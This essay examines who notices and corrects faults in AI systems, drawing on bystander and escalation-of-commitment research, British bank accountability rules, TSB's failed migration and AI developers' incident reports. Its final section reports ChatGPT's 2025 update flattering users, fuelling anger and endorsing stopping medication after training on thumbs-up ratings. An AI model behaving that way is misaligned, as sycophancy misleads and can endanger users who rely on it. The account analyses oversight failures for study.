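Most faults in AI systems lack the features that weaken the bystander effect. When a chatbot quotes the wrong fee, nobody is in visible danger, and the person who reports it risks awkwardness or extra work, which a colleague's physical presence does not protect against. However, colleagues usually know each other, which does weaken the effect.

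Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) found more hopeful results in real conflicts. In *Would I be Helped?*, they examined 219 street-camera recordings from Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. The conflicts ranged from heated arguments to serious violence, with an average of 16 bystanders. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and on average almost four did. The odds that someone would help rose by a factor of 1.1 with each additional bystander. If the chance of help were 80%, for example, ten more bystanders would raise it to about 91%.

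These figures are consistent with the bystander effect, because each person may be less willing to help in a crowd even though a crowd contains more potential helpers. Philpot and colleagues say that their study did not test whether individuals held back. They counted calming gestures and consoling a victim as help, which may have raised the rate, but the recordings were silent and so missed anyone who intervened only by speaking. The result may not carry over to companies, mainly because a street fight is obvious to everyone who sees it.

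### Paying people to volunteer

Economists have tested the volunteer's dilemma with larger groups than Diekmann used. In Kopányi-Peuker's *Yes, I'll do it* (2018), 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia each made a single decision. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, but each volunteer paid either €5 or €8.

| Group size | Volunteered at €5 | Groups with a volunteer at €5 | Volunteered at €8 | Groups with a volunteer at €8 |
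|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 67% | 20% | 41% |
| 15 | 20% | All 6 | 11% | All 6 |
| 39 | 23% | The only group | 23% | The only group |
| About 100 | 21% | The only group | 18% | The only group |

In theory, when volunteering costs €8, a group of about 100 should have no volunteer roughly 80% of the time. In the experiment, about 17 people volunteered in such a group, spending about €136 in total on something one of them could have provided for €8. There were too few large groups to estimate how often they have no volunteer, but *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) reports the same pattern in groups of 2 to 12, where individuals volunteered less in larger groups but larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer.

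Experiments in which everyone decides simultaneously don't show the harm that waiting can do. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three instead had two minutes to find a volunteer and could see when someone had acted. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but in about two-thirds of these the volunteer acted only at the very end. The delay did no harm in the experiment, but if a chatbot had been misquoting fees during those two minutes, most of the successful groups would have acted only after nearly all of the harm was done.

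Of these experiments, the closest to ordinary work took place on a German online job platform. For *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired people to rate online comments for hate speech, without telling them they were in an experiment. After the first 30 comments, workers could volunteer to rate 30 more. If at least one member of a team volunteered, everyone in it received an extra €0.90. The analysis covers 2,142 workers, including some whose bonus depended only on their own actions.

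Among workers in teams, 53.1% volunteered, compared with 68.4% of those whose bonus depended on them alone. But team size made no difference, and the rate was between 51% and 55% in teams of 3, 30 and 300. A repeat with 2,733 participants gave almost the same result. In a smaller experiment with 338 people, Hillenbrand and colleagues told some workers that nobody would use the additional ratings. Among these workers, 71.9% volunteered in teams of 3 and 55.1% in teams of 30. When workers believe the work matters, they may think less about what the rest of the team will do.

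The results for people working alone suggest that naming an owner doesn't guarantee action. In theory, people on their own always act if acting would leave them better off, but 31.6% of these workers declined. At the volunteering rate Hillenbrand and colleagues observed in teams of three, about one team in nine would have had no volunteer. The lone workers had no duty to continue and lost only €0.90 by stopping, so an accountable owner would presumably be more reliable. But an owner who faces no consequences for doing nothing could easily be less reliable than three colleagues who share the job.

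### From strangers to colleagues

Employees could be either more or less likely to act than the people in these experiments. A duty to report problems makes it riskier for them to stay silent, especially if an email shows that they knew. But reporting a fault may annoy a colleague or a manager, whereas Hillenbrand and colleagues assured their workers that refusing would not affect their ratings on the platform. A duty to report does not guarantee that people will act, since the Commonwealth Bank employees who discussed the two unreported deposits in 2013 worked on compliance with the reporting rules.

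A more important difference is that anyone in these experiments, as in Diekmann's model, could solve the problem alone. If the only team that can change a chatbot's prompt is waiting for legal advice, it makes no difference how many people noticed the fault. The experiments therefore give good reason to let many people raise an alarm, which should shorten the detection lag, but little guidance on who should decide how to respond.

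### People who chose the failing project

Once one person is in charge, colleagues no longer have to guess who will act. But the person in charge of a product is often the one who approved its launch. Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people keep investing in a failing course of action because they have already committed to it.

In the classic experiment, reported in *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played a company executive who had $10 million to spend on research and development in one of two divisions. Half chose the division themselves, while the other half read that another executive had chosen it. All the students then saw how the division had performed over the next five years and divided a further $20 million between the two divisions. The table shows how much went to the division that had received the original money.

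| Who made the first choice | Division did badly | Division did well |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $13.07 million | $9.18 million |
| Another executive | $9.43 million | $8.35 million |

Students who had made the original choice gave the struggling division $13.07 million, $3.64 million more than students who had not, which suggests escalation. The larger amount is not irrational in itself, because a struggling division may need more money.

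Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, reran the condition in which students had made a choice that turned out badly, and observed no escalation. Białek and colleagues (2021) found none among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support. Escalation probably happens in some circumstances, but the evidence is too mixed to assume that any particular executive will stick with a failing product.

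*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989) studied 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm, rather than students. In the scenario they read, the firm had set aside $100,000 to win a $1 million sale and had spent $60,000 of it, but the customer now seemed likely to choose a competitor. Participants could keep the remaining $40,000 or spend it on a 20% chance of recovering the whole $100,000. Spending it would bring back $20,000 on average, so stopping was the better choice. Half the participants read that they had authorised the original budget, and the other half read that a predecessor had.

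Barton and colleagues found what they call "conditional support" for separating the first decision from later ones. The participants knew the business, but they only imagined having made the original decision, so that decision was probably easier to abandon than a launch they had argued for in front of colleagues.

People may also have a reputational reason to persist with a decision. In experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that observers rated people who kept investing after an earlier investment as more competent and confident than people who stopped. An executive who rolls back a model could therefore lose standing even if the rollback is right. Carrie Tolstedt at Wells Fargo had even stronger incentives to persist.

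None of these experiments involved an AI system, but they give a moderately good reason not to leave the decision to roll back entirely to whoever approved the launch. That person usually knows the product best and should be able to stop it, but so should someone who did not approve it.

### Bad loans and new executives

Banks offer a test outside the laboratory, because they regularly have to decide whether to admit that a loan has gone bad. They admit it by setting money aside for expected losses and by writing off loans they have given up on. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks over nine years to see whether these admissions became more common after a change of leadership.

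After senior managers left, banks set aside more for bad loans and wrote more of them off. Changes on the board of directors had no such effect. This pattern is consistent with escalation, since managers are closer than directors to the original lending decisions. The evidence also comes from people whose careers and money were at stake.

Other explanations are possible, however. New executives benefit from declaring losses early, because their predecessors get the blame and later profits look better by comparison. Boards may also replace managers when they already suspect the loans are bad. A bank that writes off more loans is not necessarily judging them more accurately. A new head of product might likewise withdraw a predecessor's chatbot too readily, which would be a false stop.

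Replacing executives is a drastic way to get a fresh judgement. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) found mixed results on whether transferring responsibility reduces escalation. A company that asks a second executive to review a launch should therefore check that this person is independent. For example, a new decision-maker who chose the product's defenders as advisers might soon share their commitment to it.

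### Deciding in advance when to stop

Companies often schedule reviews to catch failing projects. According to Schmidt's *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, they still take some products through these reviews and to market despite poor forecasts, and then lose far more than if they had stopped earlier. Scheduling a review does not establish which results would be bad enough to stop a project.

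Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several remedies and found support for setting minimum targets in advance and changing policy if the project missed them. The invented bank could have decided before launch to stop its chatbot from quoting fees if more than 1% of a weekly sample were wrong. The chatbot's error rate was 5%, so the first sample would probably have triggered the stop, without anyone having to establish the cause or admit to a bad decision. The method works only for faults that someone thought to measure, so it would not have caught ChatGPT's goblins.

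Simonson and Staw also found that people were more willing to change course when failure was less threatening to them. Barton and colleagues tested a similar idea by telling some participants that their original decision had shown good judgement, but this did not reduce escalation. Reassurance is easy to give, but a company should not rely on it to get decisions reversed.

The third remedy Simonson and Staw supported was to judge people by how they made a decision, not by how it turned out. Someone whose reputation depends on the result has a reason to persist with a failing decision in the hope that it recovers.

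### Answering for the method or the result

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the wider research on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that having to answer to others improves judgement only under particular conditions. People think more carefully and self-critically if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is interested in accuracy and in how people reached their decision. Finally, it helps if people don't know the audience's views, because they tend to adopt them if they do.

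People who learn that they must explain a decision only after committing to it tend to look for ways to justify it. An executive who is first asked to explain a launch after customers complain is therefore likely to defend it rather than roll it back. It would be better to tell the executive before the launch that an independent reviewer will ask, a week after it, what evidence supports keeping the system running.

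Later evidence is more favourable to accountability for results. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different forms of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their methods, though the second group shared knowledge more effectively. Holding forecasters accountable for both kept some of the advantages of each.

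Forecasters, however, eventually learn whether they were right. An executive who stops a harmless chatbot may never learn that it was harmless, and one who leaves a harmful chatbot running may hear about the harm only from a regulator. If such decisions were judged by results alone, the verdict would depend partly on luck. But people judged only on their method may follow a procedure without asking whether it works, as happened with Knight Capital's annual certificate. An owner should probably answer for both method and results, by explaining each decision and reporting how long faults lasted.

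### Sharing responsibility with an AI system

An overseer may share a decision with software as well as with colleagues. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. Each emergency had six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system blocked actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six options and others with four, two or one. The researchers made the drone crash in the last emergency whatever the participant did.

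People with only one option felt less responsible for the crash than those with two or more. They also felt that they had understood less and contributed less to the outcome. Having six options instead of two made no significant difference, so people can lose most of their options without feeling less responsible, as long as they still have a real choice. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups, so participants with one option did not simply shift responsibility to the company that had built the system.

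Participants with a single option felt less responsible, but they made better decisions in the first nine emergencies than those with six options, because the AI system always left the correct action available. Participants with two or four options did no better than those with six. A company that adopts such a system for safety may therefore get fewer errors, but its overseer may feel less responsible for those that remain. Participants could always reject every action, but they rarely did, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

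The experiment measured what people felt after a simulated crash, not whether they would act differently next time, and each participant worked alone. It is still relevant to how companies set up human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar, treats oversight as something organisations must set up deliberately. If a monitoring tool recommends a rollback and the employee on duty can only click "approve", the company can record who approved the decision but may have no one who feels responsible for it. A second workable option, such as restricting the affected feature while the model stays online, would give the employee a real choice.

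## What happened when regulators made named bank executives accountable

In most experiments, people who fail to act lose a small payment or nothing. Senior bankers in Britain can lose much more. Since 2016, the law has required banks to name the executive accountable for each important part of the business, and regulators can fine these executives or bar them from senior jobs. The rules give a whole industry accountable owners, and British regulators now apply them to banks' AI systems as well.

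### How the British regime works

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that senior bankers had avoided accountability by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, reports that all the commission's witnesses agreed that the culture of banks had to change. The resulting Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in March 2016 and was extended to insurers in December 2018 and most other financial firms a year later. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, runs the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat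 their customers.

The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how the regime works. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what that person answers for. The bank also draws up a responsibilities map covering its whole management. Some duties come with the job. The head of operations, for instance, answers for internal operations and technology. The bank must assign other duties, such as responsibility for its approach to outsourcing, to one or more senior managers. A regulator must approve each senior manager before they start, except for temporary cover of up to 12 weeks.

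The map is organised by function and does not have to list every computer system. It might not have prevented the long dispute at Commonwealth Bank over who owned the collateral system, but it could have shown earlier which executives had to settle the dispute.

Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to keep their area under control and within the rules, and to supervise any work they delegate. When judging whether they did, the PRA may consider the size and complexity of the firm and how well the person monitored the delegated work. At the invented bank, the head of digital banking could leave the chatbot's prompt to a product team, but would struggle to defend never having asked how often the chatbot was wrong. An executive whose area failed badly may still have met the standard, because the test is mainly about how they managed it.

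Banks can also punish their own staff by withholding deferred bonuses and reclaiming some already paid. A bank that disciplines someone for breaking the conduct rules must notify the regulators, and a new employer must obtain references covering the previous six years. Banks themselves certify each year that staff below the senior managers who could do serious damage are fit for their jobs.

### Australia's two laws

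Australia introduced a similar system, the Banking Executive Accountability Regime, for its largest banks in July 2018 and for other banks a year later. Banks had to register their accountable executives with the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), submit a statement of each executive's responsibilities and a map of how those responsibilities were divided, and defer part of the executives' bonuses. The Financial Accountability Regime replaced it for banks in March 2024 and was extended to insurers and pension trustees a year later. APRA now shares enforcement with the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which supervises conduct.

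Under the Australian laws, an executive who fails in these duties can lose a bonus or be disqualified but, unlike in Britain, cannot be fined for the failure alone. But Australian law also makes executives who share a responsibility jointly accountable for it. Under such a rule, Credit Suisse's two co-heads would have had a weaker case for saying that someone else was responsible for the American swaps business.

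Commonwealth Bank began its reforms in the same year as the first Australian law, which makes it even harder to say what caused any later improvement at the bank. The PRA had a similar difficulty evaluating the British regime, because no other country had several years' experience of a comparable one.

### What the PRA measured

For its evaluation, the PRA surveyed individual senior managers and a sample of 140 firms, interviewed practitioners and advisers, and examined its own records. Most of the favourable evidence consists of opinions.

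| Evidence | Result | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 117 senior managers | 94% thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry | Opinion |
| Survey of governance staff at 119 firms | 96% thought so | Opinion |
| Survey of PRA supervisors, 2019 | About 70% said it had helped them hold individuals to account | Opinion |
| Banking Standards Board survey of employees | 66% in 2019 said their leaders took responsibility, up from 58% in 2016 | Opinion |
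| Bonus cuts, 2014 to 2018 | Nearly 400 failures led firms to cut a responsible person's pay | Action |
| Disciplinary notices to the PRA over about 4.5 years | 16 about senior managers, 104 about certified staff | Action |
| PRA investigations since January 2016 | 26 individuals | Action |

Reid objects, in the industry magazine article *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, that the survey covered less than a tenth of the 1,500 institutions under the regime. A more serious problem is that the 117 senior managers were answering their regulator's questions about its own rules, and the PRA itself advises caution for this reason. The small sample matters less, because if those managers were typical, the 94% figure would be accurate to within about four percentage points.

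The Banking Standards Board's figures are more persuasive because they come from an independent survey of ordinary employees. But the survey covered a wider group of staff over time, so some of the increase may reflect who answered. The first figure also dates from the year the regime began, so there is no earlier trend to compare the increase with.

Disciplinary records show little effect. The PRA could not establish that the regime had led to larger or more frequent bonus cuts than its older pay rules would have produced. The PRA supervised about 7,850 senior roles, so 16 notices in four and a half years is roughly one for every 2,200 years served in those roles. Banks cut pay after far more failures than they reported as misconduct. They may be under-reporting misconduct, but the two sets of figures cover different periods, and a bank can cut a bonus without finding that anyone broke a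 conduct rule.

The PRA did not formally reject any candidate for a senior role. In the year to September 2020, firms submitted 1,360 applications and withdrew 98. A firm can withdraw a candidate before the regulator decides, so some of these withdrawals may in effect have been refusals.

None of these figures shows whether banks took fewer risks or corrected problems faster. A better test would compare banks with asset managers and brokers, most of which the rules did not cover until December 2019. The PRA left these firms out of its evaluation because the FCA supervises them. A researcher could compare how long banks and these firms took to close serious audit findings before and after 2016, if both groups were willing to share their records. Insurers would be a poor comparison because a similar interim scheme already applied to their senior managers.

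### TSB's failed migration

The British bank TSB had a named executive responsible for moving it to a new core computer system, one of the riskiest projects a bank can undertake. Until 2018 TSB used the systems of its former parent, Lloyds, and it could have kept using them until 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in March 2015, partly to save money by moving it onto Sabadell's own system. That December TSB decided to move to a new British version of that system, which Sabadell's computing subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run.

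TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, was in charge of the move. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), he had previously run SABIS's Spanish company and had begun drafting the migration plan while still at Sabadell. He was therefore supervising a supplier he used to lead, on a project he had helped design. The PRA did not accuse him of a conflict of interest, but the experiments on escalation suggest that someone without this history would have found it easier to doubt the plan.

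His duties were clear on paper. He was accountable for the migration programme and the relationship with SABIS, and TSB's risk register named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt services. He shared responsibility for complying with the PRA's outsourcing rules with another senior manager, but SABIS fell within his share.

TSB first planned to migrate in November 2017. Abarca was instrumental in postponing that date, so he was willing to stop the project at least once. In September TSB announced a new date in early 2018, almost a month before the board approved the plan for meeting it.

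| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | Executives, including Abarca, report slow recovery from faults in services already on the new system. The chief risk officer's report warns the board that TSB still cannot gauge the risks in SABIS's services |
| 18 January 2018 | Risk staff warn that migrating in April would mean departing from three of the 15 principles meant to limit risk |
| 5 April | SABIS tells Abarca that it is confident of being ready, with some tests unfinished. Three of its four most critical subcontractors have confirmed that they are ready too |
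| 10 April | The fourth confirmation arrives as the board meets to decide whether to give up its alternative, a copy of the Lloyds system |
| 17 April | Abarca attests that SABIS is prepared |
| 18 April | The board receives a 972-page memorandum recommending the migration |
| 20 to 22 April | TSB migrates |

The data moved successfully, but many customers could not use online, mobile or telephone banking, and all 550 branches had problems. The causes were mostly errors in configuration, capacity and coding. TSB improved some services considerably within three days, but others remained faulty for months, and the disruption lasted until 10 December. It affected 1.9 million of TSB's 5.2 million customers. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*.

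Rolling back the migration was practically impossible. TSB had given up its long-term right to the Lloyds system, and there was very little time after the migration to prevent Lloyds' version from being disabled. The authority to stop the migration was therefore useful only before the launch. Afterwards, Abarca could only try to repair the new system while customers waited.

The PRA's case against Abarca concerned his conduct in the months before the launch. SABIS depended on 85 subcontractors, and TSB had no contracts with them. The subcontractors' confirmations partly described what they expected to happen, and all but one listed unfinished tests or tasks. Abarca did not ask for an update or check whether SABIS had questioned what its subcontractors told it. He also failed to ensure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the early services went wrong. The PRA concluded that his conduct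 fell "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position.

The PRA set the fine at £116,600, 15% of his annual income of £777,357, then reduced it by 30% because he settled early. He paid £81,620, a little over five weeks' income, almost five years after the migration. The PRA did not find that he had acted dishonestly, deliberately or recklessly. TSB had already paid £48.65 million, of which £29.75 million went to the FCA and £18.9 million to the PRA, according to Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023).

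Naming an owner did not prevent the failure, but it made it possible to hold someone to account, which Commonwealth Bank had found difficult after its own failure. It may even have made the other directors and executives less careful, since they relied on one paragraph from Abarca as evidence that SABIS was ready. The letter from SABIS was in an electronic data room but not in the board's papers. Having an owner let the others hold back, as in the volunteer's dilemma, which left nobody else to notice that the supplier's assurance was weak.

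TSB's migration was also heavily reviewed. The bank's risk and audit functions gave opinions on it, and outside consultants wrote more than 40 reports. Each head of a business area attested that their area was ready, and the attestations were identical except for an extra paragraph in Abarca's. The executives had to support their answers with evidence, but the identical wording suggests that they were completing a form more than judging their own areas, much as Knight Capital's managers did with their annual certificate.

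### Criticisms of the regime

The most common complaint is that regulators rarely punish anyone. The PRA opened investigations into only 26 people in nearly five years, and the cases it had concluded by 2020 mainly concerned breaches of older rules. In April 2022 the FCA was investigating 47 senior managers and 16 other people under the regime, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. An open investigation does not mean the person did anything wrong, but the law firm expected more fines within two years.

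The PRA replies that it uses the regime mainly to supervise. After important meetings, it increasingly writes to ask a bank which senior manager is responsible for dealing with a particular risk. Sam Woods, the head of the PRA, said in 2018 that it would ask "which senior manager is on the hook". This seems more likely than fines to speed up corrections, because a supervisor can ask about progress every month, whereas Abarca's fine took five years. But the PRA has not published how long banks take to fix problems with and without a named manager.

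Executives who fear punishment may also produce paperwork to protect themselves. A board member who received TSB's 972 pages on the day of the decision could not have read them all carefully. In the PRA's survey, however, 97% of firms said they had built the regime into their ordinary work to some degree. Some also reported better handovers between executives and clearer responsibilities for the board. A handover record would be especially useful for an AI system that stays in use after the executive who launched it has left.

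The mandatory references may also discourage openness. Firms told the PRA they were nervous about hiring anyone whose reference contained an adverse comment, and employees were in turn sensitive to such comments. The PRA worried that some firms were using references too harshly, and pointed out that people can learn from mistakes. If staff expect a reported error to appear in their references for six years, they have a reason not to record the first warning, and leaving it unrecorded would lengthen the detection lag.

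The facts only partly support seeing Abarca as a scapegoat, or one of Elish's "moral crumple zones". He was responsible for a supplier that the whole board had chosen to rely on, but the PRA fined him for what he personally failed to check, and the bank's penalty was almost 600 times larger than his. The criticism would better fit a fine imposed on a senior manager for misconduct by the people below them. Macfarlanes considers it an open question whether the regulators would hold senior managers liable for such misconduct.

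Some directors also feared that naming individuals would weaken the board's collective judgement by dividing directors into those with personal duties and those without. The PRA saw no sign of this, and most firms in its survey thought individual and collective responsibility complemented each other, though a few reported tension. TSB's experience supports this worry more than the survey does, because its board could have asked to see the SABIS letter no matter who was responsible for the supplier.

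### Lighter rules in 2025 and 2026

HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) later proposed reducing the regime's burden on firms without undermining its overall effect on standards. The regulators had already begun to approve senior managers more quickly.

A Financial Services and Markets Bill would remove the more prescriptive requirements from legislation. By July 2026 it had reached its committee stage in the House of Lords. The law firm Simmons & Simmons expected it to become law by the end of the year, but was unsure how political changes at Number 10 would affect it (*SMCR+ View*, 2026).

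Less paperwork need not weaken accountability. The statement of responsibilities was a small part of TSB's documentation, but it mattered more to the case against Abarca than the hundreds of pages of attestations and opinions. A reform that kept the statements and simplified the rest would preserve most of what the PRA used. But there is little evidence on which parts of the regime change behaviour, so the government cannot be sure which it can safely remove.

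### Which executive answers for a bank's AI?

When a bank's AI system misbehaves, several senior managers could be responsible. The head of technology runs the system, the chief risk officer oversees its risks, and the head of a business area uses it to serve customers. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks a business head is unlikely to avoid responsibility by blaming the other two. Each senior manager may have to show that they took "reasonable steps" with the AI tools in their own area.

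This gives every business head a reason to pay attention, but it does not establish who should correct a system that several areas share, such as the invented bank's chatbot. A bank could resolve this by listing the shared system in one executive's statement of responsibilities and giving that executive the authority to stop it.

According to Addleshaw Goddard, the House of Commons Treasury Committee heard evidence that unclear expectations and fear of personal liability might be discouraging some firms from using AI. The committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026) called on regulators to give more guidance.

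The official replies, in April, relied on existing rules. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarises them. The Treasury pointed out that firms already had to manage the risks of their technology. The Bank of England rejected the committee's description of its approach as "wait and see". The FCA referred to its 2024 explanation of how the regime applies to AI, and to the Mills Review, which it had begun in January.

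The committee had also wanted the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, and the Treasury expected to make its first decisions that year. Designation brings a supplier under the financial regulators' supervision. This would give regulators some direct influence over an AI developer, whereas the senior managers' rules apply only to the bank that uses its model.

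The Mills Review, which the FCA published in July, found that the regulatory framework "remains sound" (Slaughter and May, *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*). The review leaves the Senior Managers Regime unchanged, and A&O Shearman expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI (*Report issued by the Mills Review*). But according to Freshfields (2026), the review expects the regime to come under increasing pressure as AI systems begin to act on behalf of firms and customers. An executive can supervise employees who consult a chatbot much like other employees, but it is harder to say what supervision is reasonable when software makes thousands of payments before anyone checks them.

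In October the FCA published further guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn partly from its supervisory work. It is meant to help firms apply the existing framework, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). The lawyer David Rundle argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that it did little to clarify what regulators expected. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that other lawyers took the guidance as a warning and expected tougher supervision and enforcement after the FCA detected failings at more than 200 firms.

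The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed in November and covers AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. It sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Firms that use such systems, and their senior managers, are still bound by their regulatory obligations, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Executives therefore can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software, but they still have to work out how much testing and monitoring is reasonable.

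TSB's case offers some guidance, because a bank that buys a language model is in a similar position. It depends on a developer, which may depend on cloud companies and other suppliers that the bank has no contract with. By the standard the PRA applied to Abarca, an executive should find out which tests the developer has finished before accepting its statement that a new version is ready, and should reassess the developer if early trials go badly. The PRA also held that executives "cannot outsource their responsibilities". However, SABIS belonged to TSB's parent company, and a bank may find it much harder to get information about testing from a large AI developer with thousands of other customers.

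### Rules for bank models

Britain's PRA also has principles on model risk, published in 2023, for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Model risk is the risk that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused, and the PRA expects each of these banks to give a senior manager overall responsibility for managing it. The principles apply to models built with any type of technology, but according to Regulation Tomorrow, the Bank of England deliberately included factors relevant to AI and intended to develop them further in 2026.

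That senior manager is accountable for how the bank tests and approves models, but doesn't necessarily decide whether to roll one back. At JPMorgan, such a manager would have been accountable for the failure to enforce the conditions of the model's approval, but the traders' boss might still have been the one who could stop its use. A bank needs to make clear which of the two can stop the use of a model without waiting for the other.

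American regulators have taken a different approach. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced guidance on model risk from 2011. The new guidance, announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), covers the testing, monitoring and governance of models, including clear roles and responsibilities. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

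The guidance excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes fixed-rule software with no statistical or economic theory behind it. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model would therefore be covered, but Knight Capital's router probably would not, and neither would the invented bank's chatbot. The older guidance had been in force for nine months when JPMorgan adopted its faulty model, so coverage does not guarantee prompt correction.

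Banks still have to decide how to control the systems that the guidance omits. *SR 26-2 lands*, from Roval AI, a company that sells AI products, quotes a sentence in the guidance that tells banks to rely on their own risk management and governance for such tools. Critics consider this too little help, and American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says that bankers must sort out agentic AI for themselves. The regulators had a fair reason not to write detailed rules, which could soon be out of date. But they could have asked banks to name the person who can stop a misbehaving system. That requirement would not prescribe how to test a language model, and it would need updating much less often than rules about the technology. Instead, they planned to ask banks for information about their use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

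## Incident reports from AI developers

American regulators did not ask banks to name the person who can stop a misbehaving AI system, and the companies that build these systems rarely name one publicly. But when a fault attracts enough attention, the developer often publishes an account of it, with dates, causes and promised improvements. Outsiders can use these accounts to work out who noticed the fault and to measure at least some of the delays before it was corrected. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published several, as has xAI, Elon Musk's company, whose chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X.

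### ChatGPT's flattery

OpenAI began moving ChatGPT users to an updated version of its GPT-4o model on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was too eager to please users. OpenAI later wrote that it flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists examples that users reported, including one in which ChatGPT endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the fault, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

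The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model to produce answers like those users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, and tried it out on a small number of users. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mainly covered harm by malicious users. None of the tests measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. For this update, the automated test results were good and trial users liked it. Some of the experienced staff who tested the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not identify the problem as flattery. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the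 update on these impressions alone, and it chose to launch.

The user trial was a poor check for flattery because it measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn those ratings. Users who enjoy flattery could therefore skew both the training and the test, a common-mode error of the kind Sagan describes. The expert testers were the only reviewers with a different source of evidence, and they apparently could not veto the release.

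OpenAI's decision to launch the update despite testers' doubts is easier to defend without hindsight. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had found something slightly off in most of them, blocking the launch each time would have held back several updates unnecessarily. OpenAI does not disclose how often testers had raised such doubts before, so outsiders cannot tell how seriously it should have taken these.

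After the launch, OpenAI staff watched early usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday they began the rollback, which took about 24 hours. If the testers' remark counts as the first recorded warning, there was no detection lag and the decision lag was about three days. Otherwise, OpenAI took up to three days to detect the fault and acted on it within hours. It acted before establishing the cause, which it was still investigating when it published its full account on 2 May.

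In that account, OpenAI writes of the launch, "We then had a decision to make," but does not say who weighed the testers' doubts against the trial, who could have blocked the update or who ordered the rollback. Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 who had been accountable for authorising the release. OpenAI's head of model behaviour, Joanne Jang, answered users' questions on Reddit afterwards, but that does not show she had the authority to prevent the fault. Engineers often leave names out of such reports so that colleagues will be willing to admit mistakes. OpenAI could have done the same and still disclosed which role was responsible for the decision.

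### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also promised to test for flattery, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even subtle changes. The promise about blocking launches matters most here because it would let the expert testers' doubts outweigh a favourable trial.

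There is little evidence on whether the company kept these promises. In July 2025 Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. The goblin habit, which OpenAI noticed after launching GPT-5.1 that November, also came from a faulty reward in training. However, it is weak evidence about the promises, because few people would block a launch over such a minor problem.

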